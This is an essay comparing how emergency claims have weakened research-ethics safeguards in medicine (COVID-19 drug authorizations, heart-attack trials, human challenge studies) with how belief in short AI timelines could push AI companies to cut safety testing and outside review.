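# How claims of emergency weaken research ethics and safety rules: the record from medicine and war, and AI labs that expect short timelines

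## What research oversight does and what an emergency changes

Research oversight consists of the rules, committees and tests that protect people from harmful experiments. Nearly all of it takes time, so emergencies put it under strain. In March 2020, as COVID-19 filled hospitals, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed doctors to give hospital patients hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, outside clinical trials, before any large trial had shown that it helped them. That same month, British researchers began RECOVERY, a trial that randomly chose which patients received the drug to find out whether it worked.

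The companies that build the most capable AI models now face a version of this choice. Some people in the field hold short timelines, meaning they expect AI that can match or exceed top human experts within a few years. If they are right, a few months of safety checks would take up a large share of the time left. The weight of that argument depends on what the checks do, and medicine has had far longer than the AI industry to learn what they do.

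### The layers of medical oversight

Informed consent is a person's free agreement to take part in research after learning its purpose and risks. It stops researchers from experimenting on people without their knowledge. The *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the latest revision of the World Medical Association's 1964 ethics code, requires researchers to tell each volunteer about the study's aims, methods, risks, expected benefits, funding and conflicts of interest, and about the right to refuse or withdraw without reprisal. If the volunteer depends on the researcher, as a patient depends on a doctor, someone outside that relationship must ask for consent.

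Consent alone is weak protection, because very sick people will agree to almost anything and few volunteers can judge a trial's design. So an ethics review board, which Americans call an institutional review board or IRB, must approve research on people before it starts. Its main purpose is to take the final judgement about acceptable risk away from the person who wants to run the experiment. The World Medical Association asks that the board be independent enough to resist pressure from researchers and sponsors, include at least one member of the general public, and have the right to suspend a study already under way. Researchers also need the board's approval for any change to the protocol, the written plan of the study. This requirement is especially important under time pressure, when researchers are tempted to loosen the plan halfway through.

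The randomised controlled trial guards against a different problem, honest error. Suppose doctors give a useless drug only to younger patients, and 5 in 100 of them die, compared with 20 in 100 of the older, untreated patients. The drug will appear to cut deaths by three quarters. If doctors instead assign the drug at random, age and every other difference between patients, including those nobody thought to measure, will tend to balance out between the groups. A large gap in deaths is then evidence that the drug has an effect.

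Somebody has to watch for harm while a trial is running, but the people running it should not see the results early. An independent group called a data monitoring board therefore reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial. The board protects participants from a treatment that turns out to be dangerous, and it helps prevent a trial from ending too early on weak evidence. With the usual 5 percent threshold for a false alarm, a researcher who tests the accumulating data five times and stops at the first "significant" result will declare a useless drug effective about 14 percent of the time. For this reason, boards usually require much stronger evidence at an early look than at the end.

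Drug approval comes last. However confident an American company is in a new drug, it ordinarily cannot sell it until FDA reviewers have examined the evidence and found the drug safe and effective.

Emergency use authorization is the official way around that last step: US permission to use a medical product in a declared emergency on less evidence than full approval requires. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) gives four conditions:

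- The threat must be capable of causing a serious or life-threatening disease.
- The product "may be effective" against it, a lower standard than the one for approval.
- Its known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks.
- No adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

Officials weigh all the available evidence, which can include animal and laboratory results, so a drug can reach patients without a randomised trial. The agency encourages but does not require companies to run controlled trials during the emergency, alongside an authorization or instead of one.

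### The nearest equivalents at AI companies

AI companies have rough counterparts to some of these layers. Pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release, serves part of the purpose of a clinical trial. The safety report that a company publishes with a new model, usually called a "system card", resembles the trial's published results. A frontier safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a company's published policy on which safeguards its most capable models need. It is closest to a trial protocol, since the company commits in advance to what it will do if a test turns out badly. Outside evaluators, who test models or check the company's own tests, are the closest counterpart to the ethics committee and the monitoring board.

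AI companies have more power over their own oversight than medical researchers do. A medical researcher needs the committee's agreement to amend a protocol, but an AI company writes its own framework and can change it. Outside evaluators mostly see what the company agrees to show them, while a monitoring board routinely sees the trial data. None of the AI measures listed corresponds to informed consent.

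Some of these practices are now legal duties. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, reports that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted duties to assess catastrophic risks, publish reports on new models and tell the authorities about serious incidents. The framework and the published report are therefore compulsory for California's largest developers, but testing is compulsory only in a loose sense. California trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), so each company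 still chooses its tests and decides what counts as a bad result.

Outside checking remains largely voluntary. California legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits, due to start in 2030, to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analyst for the state Assembly. Cooley finds no audit requirement in New York's law either. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois will require audits, but only from 1 January 2028, and the auditor's main job will be to check whether the company has complied with the law. That is a narrower question than whether its model is safe. None of the three states requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must before selling a drug.

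### Declared emergencies and emergency framing

A declared emergency has a legal basis and usually an end. Before the FDA can authorize anything on emergency terms, the US Secretary of Health and Human Services must declare that circumstances justify it. The declaration must rest on one of four official findings: a domestic emergency, a military emergency, a public health emergency, or a material threat to national security or to the health of Americans abroad. For the first three, a "significant potential" for an emergency is enough. The declaration ends when the Secretary finds that the circumstances no longer exist, or when the product is approved for the use the declaration covers. All authorizations based on the declaration end when it does.

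That end can take years to come. According to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page, the COVID-19 declaration for drugs and biological products took effect on 27 March 2020. It is legally separate from the wider public health emergency, which expired on 11 May 2023, according to HHS's *COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* page. The Secretary found on 29 June 2026 that circumstances no longer justified the emergency use of COVID-19 drugs. The FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* page says the remaining authorizations will lapse on 29 June 2027, about four years after the public health emergency expired. The FDA was still using a declaration from May 2013 in June 2024, when it reissued its authorization for a test for MERS, a respiratory virus.

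Even with a statute, a responsible official and a procedure for ending them, some "temporary" authorizations of unapproved products have lasted a decade or more. Some of this delay has innocent reasons. The law requires the Secretary to give enough notice for the products to be disposed of in an orderly way, and there may never be a company willing to pay for full approval of a diagnostic test for a rare virus.

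Emergency framing means presenting a situation as so urgent that ordinary rules should not apply, whether or not anyone has legally declared an emergency. A manager does this by telling a safety team that there is no time for the full set of tests because a rival is close or transformative AI is two years off. The manager may be right about the urgency. But nobody has to sign a finding, no list of conditions limits what the claim can excuse, and the claim has no expiry date. The missing expiry date is a problem when the claim rests on a forecast, because someone who expects a decisive event within two years can move the date when it doesn't happen and keep making the same argument.

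Formal declarations of emergency and informal appeals to emergency often occur together. During a pandemic, a government may have formally declared an emergency while doctors, politicians and companies cite the same emergency to justify steps the declaration never covered. An exception made during a real crisis may therefore still lack a legal basis.

### Removing waiting and removing protection

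People can speed up research oversight by removing delays or by removing protections, and those who ask for speed do not always say which they want. An ethics committee that meets within two days of receiving a protocol, instead of at its usual monthly meeting, can still ask all its questions and refuse approval. The World Health Organization's *Guidance for research ethics committees for rapid review of research* (2020), written for public health emergencies, is an example of removing delays. Doctors remove a protection when they give everyone an unproven drug, with no comparison group. They save the months that a trial would take, but they give up the means of learning whether the drug works.

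Much of the delay in ordinary research protects no one. Paperwork sits in queues, one office waits for another to finish, or a committee doesn't meet until next month. A crisis is a good reason to remove this kind of delay. A useful test of whether a faster process keeps its protections is whether someone independent still performs the check, with the same information and the same power to say no.

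Some waiting, however, protects people. A trial with four weeks of follow-up will miss a side effect that appears six weeks after an injection, however many volunteers it enrols. Similarly, an AI company that gives its testers five days when they need twenty has cut short the search for dangerous behaviour, even if they complete every item on the checklist. It may save time with little loss of safety if it starts testing an early version of the model while training continues, provided it repeats the important tests on the final version.

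Emergency use authorization gets medical products to patients sooner, partly by accepting weaker evidence, which reduces protection. The defence is that this reduction is made openly, an official is accountable for it, and the benefits must still outweigh the risks based on what is known at the time.

### What the research codes ask for in an emergency

The World Medical Association addressed emergencies in a one-sentence paragraph of the 2024 Declaration of Helsinki. The paragraph acknowledges that new knowledge and treatments may be urgently needed in a public health emergency, but it grants no exception and says "it remains essential to uphold the ethical principles in this Declaration". The American Medical Association (2024) listed the paragraph among the new ones and linked it to the COVID-19 pandemic in *Declaration of Helsinki revised to modernize research ethics standards*. The Declaration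 also rules out the usual argument for an exception by stating that the goal of gaining knowledge can never take precedence over the rights and interests of the individual participant.

The Declaration allows one exception for urgency in individual cases, with limits set in advance. If a patient is unconscious, no legal representative is available and the research cannot wait, researchers may enrol the patient without consent. They may do so only if the condition that prevents consent is a necessary feature of the group under study, the protocol gives the reasons for including such patients, and an ethics committee has approved the research. They must then obtain consent to continue from the patient or a representative as soon as possible.

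The 2016 ethical guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) give practical advice on disasters and disease outbreaks in Guideline 20. CIOMS also holds that the principles stay in force, but it expects procedures to change because researchers may need new ones to honour the principles quickly. Ethics committees can screen partial protocols before a disaster, and scientists can agree in advance on how to share data and samples. A specialist national or regional committee can do a fast first review and monitor the study afterwards. CIOMS cautions that advance review of a generic plan cannot replace review of the specific study, which local committees should review whenever possible.

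CIOMS tells researchers to explore alternatives to the standard randomised trial that might work faster or give more patients access to a promising treatment. Any alternative must be scientifically valid, because a study that isn't has no social value and must not go ahead. CIOMS also holds that disaster victims can make a voluntary decision to take part, even though they are under duress. Researchers must take particular care to explain to them that an experiment is not humanitarian aid. Relief work takes priority when it competes with research for the same nurses and doctors.

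Both codes also address the situation the FDA faced in March 2020, when patients wanted an unproven drug. The World Medical Association permits doctors to try an unproven treatment on an individual patient when approved options are inadequate and the patient cannot join a trial. The doctor must get expert advice and informed consent and must avoid compromising trials, and researchers should afterwards study the treatment properly. CIOMS is more concerned about widespread emergency use, because patients who can get a drug without joining a trial have less reason to join one, which can leave too few participants to find out whether the drug works. It therefore tells health authorities and researchers to avoid widespread use without adequate records of what happens to the patients.

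## The argument that there is no time for the usual rules

Health officials who hold back an unproven drug, as CIOMS advises, take a risk of their own. If the drug works, some of the patients who die during the wait would have lived. The argument for an exception starts there and has four steps:

1. Each day without an effective treatment costs lives.
2. The safeguard, whether a trial, a committee's review or a consent procedure, takes time.
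3. The safeguard prevents less harm than the delay causes.
4. Doctors and officials should therefore skip it.

People also make this argument outside emergencies. In the *Boston Globe*, the psychologist Steven Pinker criticized the everyday ethics review of medical research, writing that "slowing down research has a massive human cost", according to Clinical Research News' *Steven Pinker and the Price of Bioethics* (2015). During COVID-19, two commentators, Stoeklé and Hervé, went further and held that ethics "is only useful if you have the time", as cited in *Back to WHAT?* (Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues, 2020).

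Most people accept that checks take time and that delay can cause deaths. But whether the delay does more harm than the check does good depends on the case, and finding out requires numbers for both.

### Comparing the two risks

For a new drug, the safeguard is worth keeping if

(chance the drug is harmful × harm per day × days until someone finds the error)

is greater than

(chance the drug works × benefit per day × days of delay).

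Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease kills 1,000 people a day. A new drug has a 10 percent chance of cutting deaths by 20 percent, which would save 200 people a day. It also has a 10 percent chance of raising deaths by 5 percent, which would kill 50 more people a day. Otherwise it does nothing. A trial would take 60 days.

Waiting for the trial costs 0.10 × 200 × 60 = 1,200 expected deaths, meaning deaths weighted by how likely they are. If doctors skip the trial and a harmful drug would stay in use for a year, the expected cost is 0.10 × 50 × 365 = 1,825 deaths, so the trial is worth the wait. The result changes if doctors would find the mistake sooner:

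| Days until someone finds the error | Expected deaths from skipping the trial | Expected deaths from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 300 | 1,200 | Skip |
| 240 | 1,200 | 1,200 | Equal |
| 365 | 1,825 | 1,200 | Wait |
| 730 | 3,650 | 1,200 | Wait |

The drug and the disease are the same in every row. With these numbers, someone who wants to skip the trial has to believe that doctors would notice a harmful drug within 240 days. This break-even point also depends on the drug's chance of working. If that chance is 5 percent instead of 10, waiting causes only 600 expected deaths and the break-even point falls to 120 days.

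Without a trial, it would be hard to tell that a harmful drug had raised daily deaths from 1,000 to 1,050, because deaths in an epidemic rise and fall by more than that for other reasons.

Skipping the trial also shifts the burden of proof from the drug's supporters, who would have had to show that it helps, to its critics, who may have to show that it does harm once it is standard treatment. Suppose that 20 percent of hospital patients with the disease die. A trial of about 2,900 patients would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the death rate to 16 percent. If it found no benefit, doctors wouldn't adopt the drug, and nobody would have to establish whether it was useless or slightly harmful. If the drug were already standard treatment, critics would need about 51,000 patients to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 21 percent. Skipping the first trial can therefore delay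 the discovery of an error.

A better version of the proposal is to release the drug and run the trial at the same time. In the example, this is better than waiting if the trial finishes and doctors act on the result within 240 days. An emergency use authorization can work this way. The plan fails if easy access leaves the trial short of patients, as CIOMS warns, or if officials are reluctant to withdraw a treatment that the public has come to expect.

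The calculation also treats a useless drug as harmless, and the drug in the example has an 80 percent chance of being useless. In a real epidemic, giving patients a useless drug uses up money and nurses' time, and those patients could have joined a trial of something better.

### London and Kimmelman's case against exceptions

The best-known case against lowering research standards for COVID-19 is *Against pandemic research exceptionalism*, a 2020 paper in *Science* by the ethicists Alex John London and Jonathan Kimmelman. They rejected the view that a crisis justifies lower standards of research design, ethics or reporting, and traced this view, research exceptionalism, to three assumptions.

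One claim is that flawed evidence now is better than good evidence later. London and Kimmelman reply that urgency doesn't remove the problems that careful methods exist to solve. Small early studies routinely produce promising results that later trials fail to confirm. Even effective drugs rarely have benefits large enough to detect in a small study without a control group. A false lead also draws scarce resources towards a useless treatment and makes patients and doctors reluctant to take part in a randomised trial, which can delay a reliable answer.

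Another assumption is that randomisation conflicts with a doctor's duty to each patient. London and Kimmelman answer with "clinical equipoise", a state of real uncertainty about which of two treatments is better. If a trial starts in that state, no participant receives care that anyone knows to be inferior. A doctor who is already sure that the drug works will find this unconvincing, but small studies often make doctors sure when they shouldn't be.

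The remaining assumption is that researchers and sponsors may organise their studies more or less as they like. London and Kimmelman object that hospitals and governments depend on the results, so researchers owe the public information it can use. They set five conditions for a study:

- **Importance.** It addresses a major gap in the evidence. At the time of writing, researchers had registered more than 18 North American trials of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, with plans to enrol over 75,000 patients, which left fewer patients for tests of anything else.
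- **Rigorous design.** Its methods can give an unbiased answer.
- **Analytical integrity.** Researchers register the design and the analysis in advance and then follow them.
- **Complete reporting.** They publish all the planned results promptly.
- **Feasibility.** The study has a credible chance of recruiting enough patients and finishing while the evidence can still guide decisions.

A perfect trial that ends after the epidemic would fail the feasibility condition, so London and Kimmelman's standard does take time pressure into account. They propose to save time through coordination. In *COVID-19 Treatments* (Simmons 2020), a statement from Carnegie Mellon, they recommend "master protocols", which test several treatments side by side. Testing five drugs in separate trials, each with its own control group, requires ten groups of patients, while a single trial with a shared control group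 requires six. With 1,000 patients in each group, the single trial needs 4,000 fewer patients and saves the time it would take to find them, and every drug is still tested in a randomised comparison.

There is some evidence that standards slipped. *Following the science?*, an analysis of 168 clinical papers from four leading medical journals during the first wave of COVID-19, found that the COVID-19 papers had smaller samples and shorter follow-up than the others. Their methods and reporting also appeared worse. Some of this was unavoidable, since the first papers on a new virus will mostly describe cases, but a new virus doesn't justify leaving out details of how a study was done. The comparison doesn't show how many patients were worse off as a result.

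London and Kimmelman's argument is strongest against bad studies, and is a weaker reply to someone who wants to run a good trial but can't get permission to start it.

### The charge that ethics review costs lives

Simon Whitney, a physician and ethicist, has made that complaint about American review boards for years. His book *From Oversight to Overkill* draws on ISIS-2, a trial published in 1988. Until then, each cardiologist decided how to treat a heart attack, according to Undark (2024). The trial randomly assigned about 17,000 patients to aspirin, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase, both or neither. The two drugs together cut deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease in the first five weeks by 42 percent.

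In one heart attack trial, British doctors could enrol a patient after little more than mentioning that research was going on, but American patients had to sign a form of about 1,750 words while having the attack. Britain contributed about 6,000 patients and the far larger United States about 400. The British investigators blamed the American consent rules for slowing the trial and, as a result, for at least a few thousand deaths.

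Whitney and the legal scholar Carl Schneider later worked out a figure. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, sets out their calculation, which multiplies four numbers:

- 19,633 eligible American patients a month
- a fall in the death rate of about 5.6 percentage points
- eight months of delay
- a 75-point rise in the share of eligible patients who received the treatment

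The estimate of 6,538 deaths assumes that the trial would have taken eight months less if American doctors had enrolled as many patients each month as British doctors did. Other assumptions give estimates from 3,600 to 10,000 deaths, according to City Journal.

This calculation covers the deaths caused by delay, one side of the earlier comparison, but leaves out the chance that the treatment doesn't work. Whitney and Schneider could leave that out because they knew the treatment worked, whereas a review board has to decide before the trial, without knowing. David Hunter, who defends ethics review, similarly argues that delaying a trial causes no deaths if the treatment turns out not to work. If one trial in ten led to a benefit as large as that of ISIS-2, the same delay would cause about 650 deaths per trial on average. That is still a lot of deaths, though Whitney and Schneider acknowledged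 that ISIS-2 was unusual.

Hunter also separates delays caused by procedure from delays caused by an ethical duty. He argues that researchers ought to obtain consent whether or not a regulator requires it, so regulation isn't responsible for the time it takes. He is right about consent in general, but his argument doesn't settle how much a person with chest pain needs to read. With a one-page form in plain English, researchers might have met the same duty and enrolled many more Americans.

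His other reply is that researchers waiting for approval work on something else, so the total amount of research hardly falls. This may hold in normal times, but in an epidemic the delayed trial may be the one that matters, and other useful work won't help the patients who die before the trial produces results.

The critics have a stronger point about the harm that review prevents. Hunter concedes that the evidence for the benefits of review is weak, and he quotes earlier researchers who found no reliable count of how many Americans took part in research or died because of it. Astral Codex Ten's review of Whitney's book estimates that the stricter American system since the 1990s has saved fewer than ten lives per decade, against tens of thousands lost. Nobody can check the first number without better records, and the second depends on studies that never took place. Counting deaths also misses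 part of what a board does. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist, told Undark that review is a promise that reasonable people found the study acceptable to offer, and that it doesn't guarantee protection from harm.

Faults in the design of ethics review make some delays longer than necessary. City Journal reports that American boards have no appeal mechanism and that an institution's leaders may not overrule its board. This independence protects volunteers from a hospital that wants a grant, but it also leaves mistaken decisions in place. In the Australian state of New South Wales, where Hunter found usable figures for 2012, applications spent an average of 77 days in review, including 32 days back with the researchers, who were presumably revising them. Hunter himself wants to end delays that don't improve decisions, such as those caused by several committees reviewing the same study.

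ISIS-2 is poor support for skipping trials. The lives in Whitney's calculation are ones that a large randomised trial saved once it was finished. Before the trial, fewer than one in a hundred American cardiologists gave heart attack patients clot-dissolving drugs, and doctors had not recognised the benefit through their own judgement. The case is a reason to make good trials easier to join, which London and Kimmelman also want.

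### Infecting volunteers to get an answer sooner

Some ethicists proposed speeding up vaccine trials by accepting more risk to participants. In an ordinary trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait for enough of them to be exposed to the virus in daily life. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose volunteers to the virus, so they need far fewer people and much less time.

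At the end of March 2020, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith (2020), in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, proposed testing COVID-19 vaccines by deliberately exposing volunteers to the virus. Researchers would first find a dose that infected most unvaccinated volunteers without making them sicker than a natural infection would. They would then give about 100 healthy people aged 20 to 45 either a vaccine or a placebo, wait for immunity to develop, and expose all of them to the virus while keeping them in isolation. If the vaccine worked, at least 3,000 more people, including the elderly, would receive it in a short-term safety study. Regulators could then license the vaccine several months sooner than with the usual large trial.

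This plan replaces one test with another rather than simply skipping a safeguard, but it still removes some protection. If a serious side effect strikes one person in 10,000, there is about a 74 percent chance that no case will appear in a study of 3,000 vaccinated people. Eyal and colleagues would have kept following participants while regulators considered the application and after approval, but by then the vaccine might have reached millions of people.

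The moral case for deliberately infecting volunteers with COVID-19 rests on consent and on limits to the risk. Society already accepts volunteer firefighters, living organ donors and healthy people who test new drugs for toxicity. The COVID-19 volunteers would be young and healthy, would pass tests of their understanding, and would have priority for scarce treatment. They would also come from places where they were likely to catch the virus anyway, so the trial might only infect them sooner. On this view, their net risk could be low or even negative.

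The weakest part of the argument is the claim that volunteers would have caught the virus anyway. If the trial brings a vaccine sooner, some of them would have avoided infection had they not taken part. The claim is most plausible when the trial does not speed up the vaccine.

Solbakk and colleagues made the fullest case against the trials. In 2020 nobody knew the long-term effects of the virus, so they doubted that volunteers could give informed consent. Doctors had few treatments if someone became seriously ill. Results from healthy young adults might not apply to frail older people, who needed the vaccine most. Payment might attract people who had lost their jobs. Solbakk and colleagues also compared the advocates' reasoning with that of Saul Krugman, who from the 1950s infected disabled children at the Willowbrook institution in New York with hepatitis. Krugman too had said that his subjects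 would catch the disease anyway and would get better care in his unit.

The comparison with Willowbrook is a fair warning that these arguments have been made before, but the Willowbrook subjects were children who could not consent, and the COVID-19 volunteers would be informed adults. Solbakk and colleagues rely on the Declaration of Helsinki's rule that the participant's interests come first. Applied strictly, that rule would also forbid the first safety tests of any new drug on healthy people. The underlying disagreement is about how large a risk a volunteer may accept and how much must be known about that risk beforehand.

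Evans (2020) raised a more practical objection in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*. He argued that the possibility of a faster vaccine isn't enough to justify the risk, because there must also be some expectation that the study will lead to one. Other critics doubted it would, because they estimated that a reliable challenge model could take one to two years to develop, and the first vaccines were about to enter ordinary large trials.

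### The British trial

The British government went ahead and commissioned a group of universities, companies and hospitals to run a challenge study. *Human challenge models for vaccine development*, a meeting report, calls it the first and only one that researchers set up and ran during a pandemic.

The Health Research Authority, which oversees ethics review in England, formed a special committee to review COVID-19 human challenge studies before any application had arrived. According to the authority's *COVID-19 human challenge studies* (2022), the committee had 12 expert and six lay members, and its training drew on World Health Organization criteria. The members formally debated whether such studies were inherently unethical and practised on a dummy application. When Imperial College London submitted a real one in early 2021, they sent questions back to the researchers and then approved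 it on 16 February.

The committee was strict despite the advance preparation. It asked whether studies of natural infection could answer the same questions more safely, and whether the trial was still justified now that vaccines more than 90 percent effective existed. It also required researchers to give each volunteer time to reflect, test their understanding with a quiz and record the consent process.

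The trial enrolled 36 unvaccinated adults aged 18 to 30. Staff put a low dose of an early strain of the virus into their noses and kept them in quarantine for at least two weeks. The researchers started with three people, then added seven, and gave the antiviral drug remdesivir early to the six who became infected. After an independent data monitoring board reviewed the results, the researchers stopped this precautionary treatment and continued with larger groups.

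In the COVID-19 human challenge trial, 18 volunteers became infected and 16 developed mild to moderate symptoms, according to O'Hare (2022), in *COVID-19 human challenge study reveals detailed insights into infection*. Nobody became seriously ill. Thirteen lost some or all of their sense of smell for a time, and three of them had not fully recovered it after 90 days. Researchers followed the volunteers for about a year. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* later reported that infected volunteers did somewhat worse on cognitive tests than uninfected ones, although none complained of lasting problems. When critics raised ethical concerns about the trial, Chiu and Hampshire (2025), in *Response to comment about article 'changes in memory and cognition'*, replied that the WHO framework and extensive public consultation had guided its design.

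Eighteen infections without a severe case are too few to show that the procedure is safe, because the true risk of a severe case could still be as high as 15 percent by the usual statistical standard. Natural infections in young adults had given doctors a better reason for confidence by 2021, but nobody had that knowledge when Eyal and colleagues wrote.

The trial produced useful science. Symptoms and detectable virus appeared after an average of 42 hours, rather than the five to six days estimated earlier, and rapid home tests were a good guide to whether someone was carrying live virus. But the trial tested no vaccine, and its first volunteers entered only in March 2021, after ordinary trials had already delivered effective ones. The case for the risk had rested on speed, and the trial came too late to speed up the first vaccines.

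Ethics review was not the main cause of the delay. About eleven months passed between the proposal by Eyal and colleagues and the first volunteer, and the ethics committee had the application for less than seven weeks of that time.

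## How belief in short AI timelines could justify shortcuts

In 2020 the pandemic was already killing patients, but an AI company that cuts a safety check because it believes advanced AI is close must rely on a forecast of the emergency. Its argument is no stronger than its estimate of the time left, and people in the field disagree about that estimate and revise it often.

### What forecasters expect

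METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete 50% of the time. It measures that length by how long a skilled person would need, and calls it the time horizon. In March 2025 the time horizon was about one hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would take it to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

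The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Two weeks later, according to Digg, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent.

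These forecasts are about different events. A model that can do a month of programming work unaided may still be poor at running a laboratory, so anyone who claims that timelines are short should say which event they mean.

The forecasts have also moved in both directions. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario of rapid progress, 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median dates were somewhat later. That August, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reported that progress had fallen short of the very fast case he had thought plausible. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure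 to about 75 percent.

By April the forecasts were moving earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. The jump to 2027 came less than three months later. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman AI researcher soonest, had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

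The largest reason for the jump was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times. In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had implied a less than 4 percent chance of a speed-up at least that large by November.

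Some people think the extrapolations are far too steep. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He calculated that, if a model must succeed 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark. The gap leaves a lot of room for argument about when superhuman AI might arrive, but it doesn't show that it is far off, since a benchmark can exaggerate how capable models are and still correctly show that they are improving.

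### From a forecast to a shortcut

A forecast of short AI timelines can justify skipping rules only when combined with a claim about what happens to those who are late. Three such claims are common, and each puts different rules at risk.

Belief in short timelines could justify shortcuts in safety research. A method for catching deceptive AI models is no use in 2029 if developers needed it in 2027. Having another team repeat the experiments takes months, so a researcher who believes in the deadline publishes without waiting, and a company adopts the method on the strength of a single paper. This puts outside review and the length of testing at risk. Lifland and colleagues made a mild version of this choice. They opened their update by explaining that they wanted to publish quickly because the topic was urgent, that the modelling might contain errors, and that they would welcome corrections.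 A forecast with that warning does little damage, but a faulty safety method can be worse than a late one, because a company that trusts it may release a model it would otherwise have held back.

Another version of the argument is that if a careless company is about to build very powerful AI, a careful one may do more good by getting there first than by finishing its tests. This reasoning can be sound on paper. For example, the careful company might have a 60 percent chance of being first if it skips a final round of tests, and its AI would then carry a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 20 percent for the careless company's AI. The overall risk would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 percent. If running the tests would delay the careful company enough to cut its chance of being first to 50 percent, they would lower the overall risk only if they reduced the risk from its own AI to below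 2 percent.

That standard is demanding, which is why serious people find the argument persuasive. But the example assumes that the company stays careful after it drops the tests. If the tests account for most of the difference in risk between the company and its rival, the company's risk might be 15 percent without them and 5 percent with them. The overall risk is then 17 percent without the tests and 12.5 percent with them, even though running them makes the careful company less likely to win.

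The race argument gives a company reason to shorten testing and to publish less, since whatever it publishes may help its rivals. It also discourages dissent, because an employee who asks for another month of tests can look like someone who wants the wrong company to win. Each company presents itself as the careful one. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) recounts that DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, that OpenAI's founders acted partly from distrust of DeepMind, and that distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI.

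Ordinary commercial competition produces very similar talk. A company that wants customers has reason to hurry whether its leaders expect superhuman AI in two years or in forty. Short timelines add the belief that the race will end and that the winner's lead may be permanent. An executive who says only that the company has to stay ahead hasn't shown which motive is at work.

The remaining version of the argument is that institutions are too slow. Legislatures and standards bodies take years to act, so if powerful AI arrives first, waiting for them means having no rules. Illinois's audits, for instance, don't start until 2028, and Lifland and colleagues think AI may well outperform top experts at nearly everything before then. A company that accepts this timetable can conclude that it must make the decisions itself, which removes outside review and any form of public consent.

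Consent is a hard problem here even without a deadline. Häggström doubts that informed consent in the medical sense can apply to a technology that affects everyone. If each person had a veto, nobody could ever build anything large, and consent without a right to opt out is hardly consent. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and voters understand them. No country could arrange that in a year. But some institutions are late only because nobody sets them up early, and Britain had its committee for COVID-19 challenge trials ready before any researcher applied.

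### Clark's "regretful actions"

Short timelines can also be a reason for stricter rules. In *Import AI 405*, a March 2025 issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark considered what he should recommend if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027, as people with the shortest timelines expected. Until then he had favoured "no regret" actions, which help whenever powerful AI arrives: building up outside evaluation of models, getting governments to monitor AI's economic effects, investing in chips and electricity, and improving security at AI companies. He now thought these would almost certainly be too little if it came that soon.

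He therefore listed three "regretful actions", which might be right on short timelines but costly mistakes on long ones:

- Companies could tighten security against hackers and insiders so far that working there became extremely unpleasant.
- Governments could make testing by third parties compulsory before release.
- People worried about misuse could publicise or even demonstrate specific dangers to get politicians' attention.

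The first two of these add safeguards. Clark worried that they would cause friction and backlash like those he had seen in the fight over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Tighter security has mixed effects, because a company that locks down its research may also keep out the evaluators who would check it and make it harder for staff to raise concerns outside the company. Dramatising a danger risks misrepresenting the evidence. Officials may ignore the next warning if the danger doesn't appear, and a vivid demonstration may inspire someone to attempt the harm it shows.

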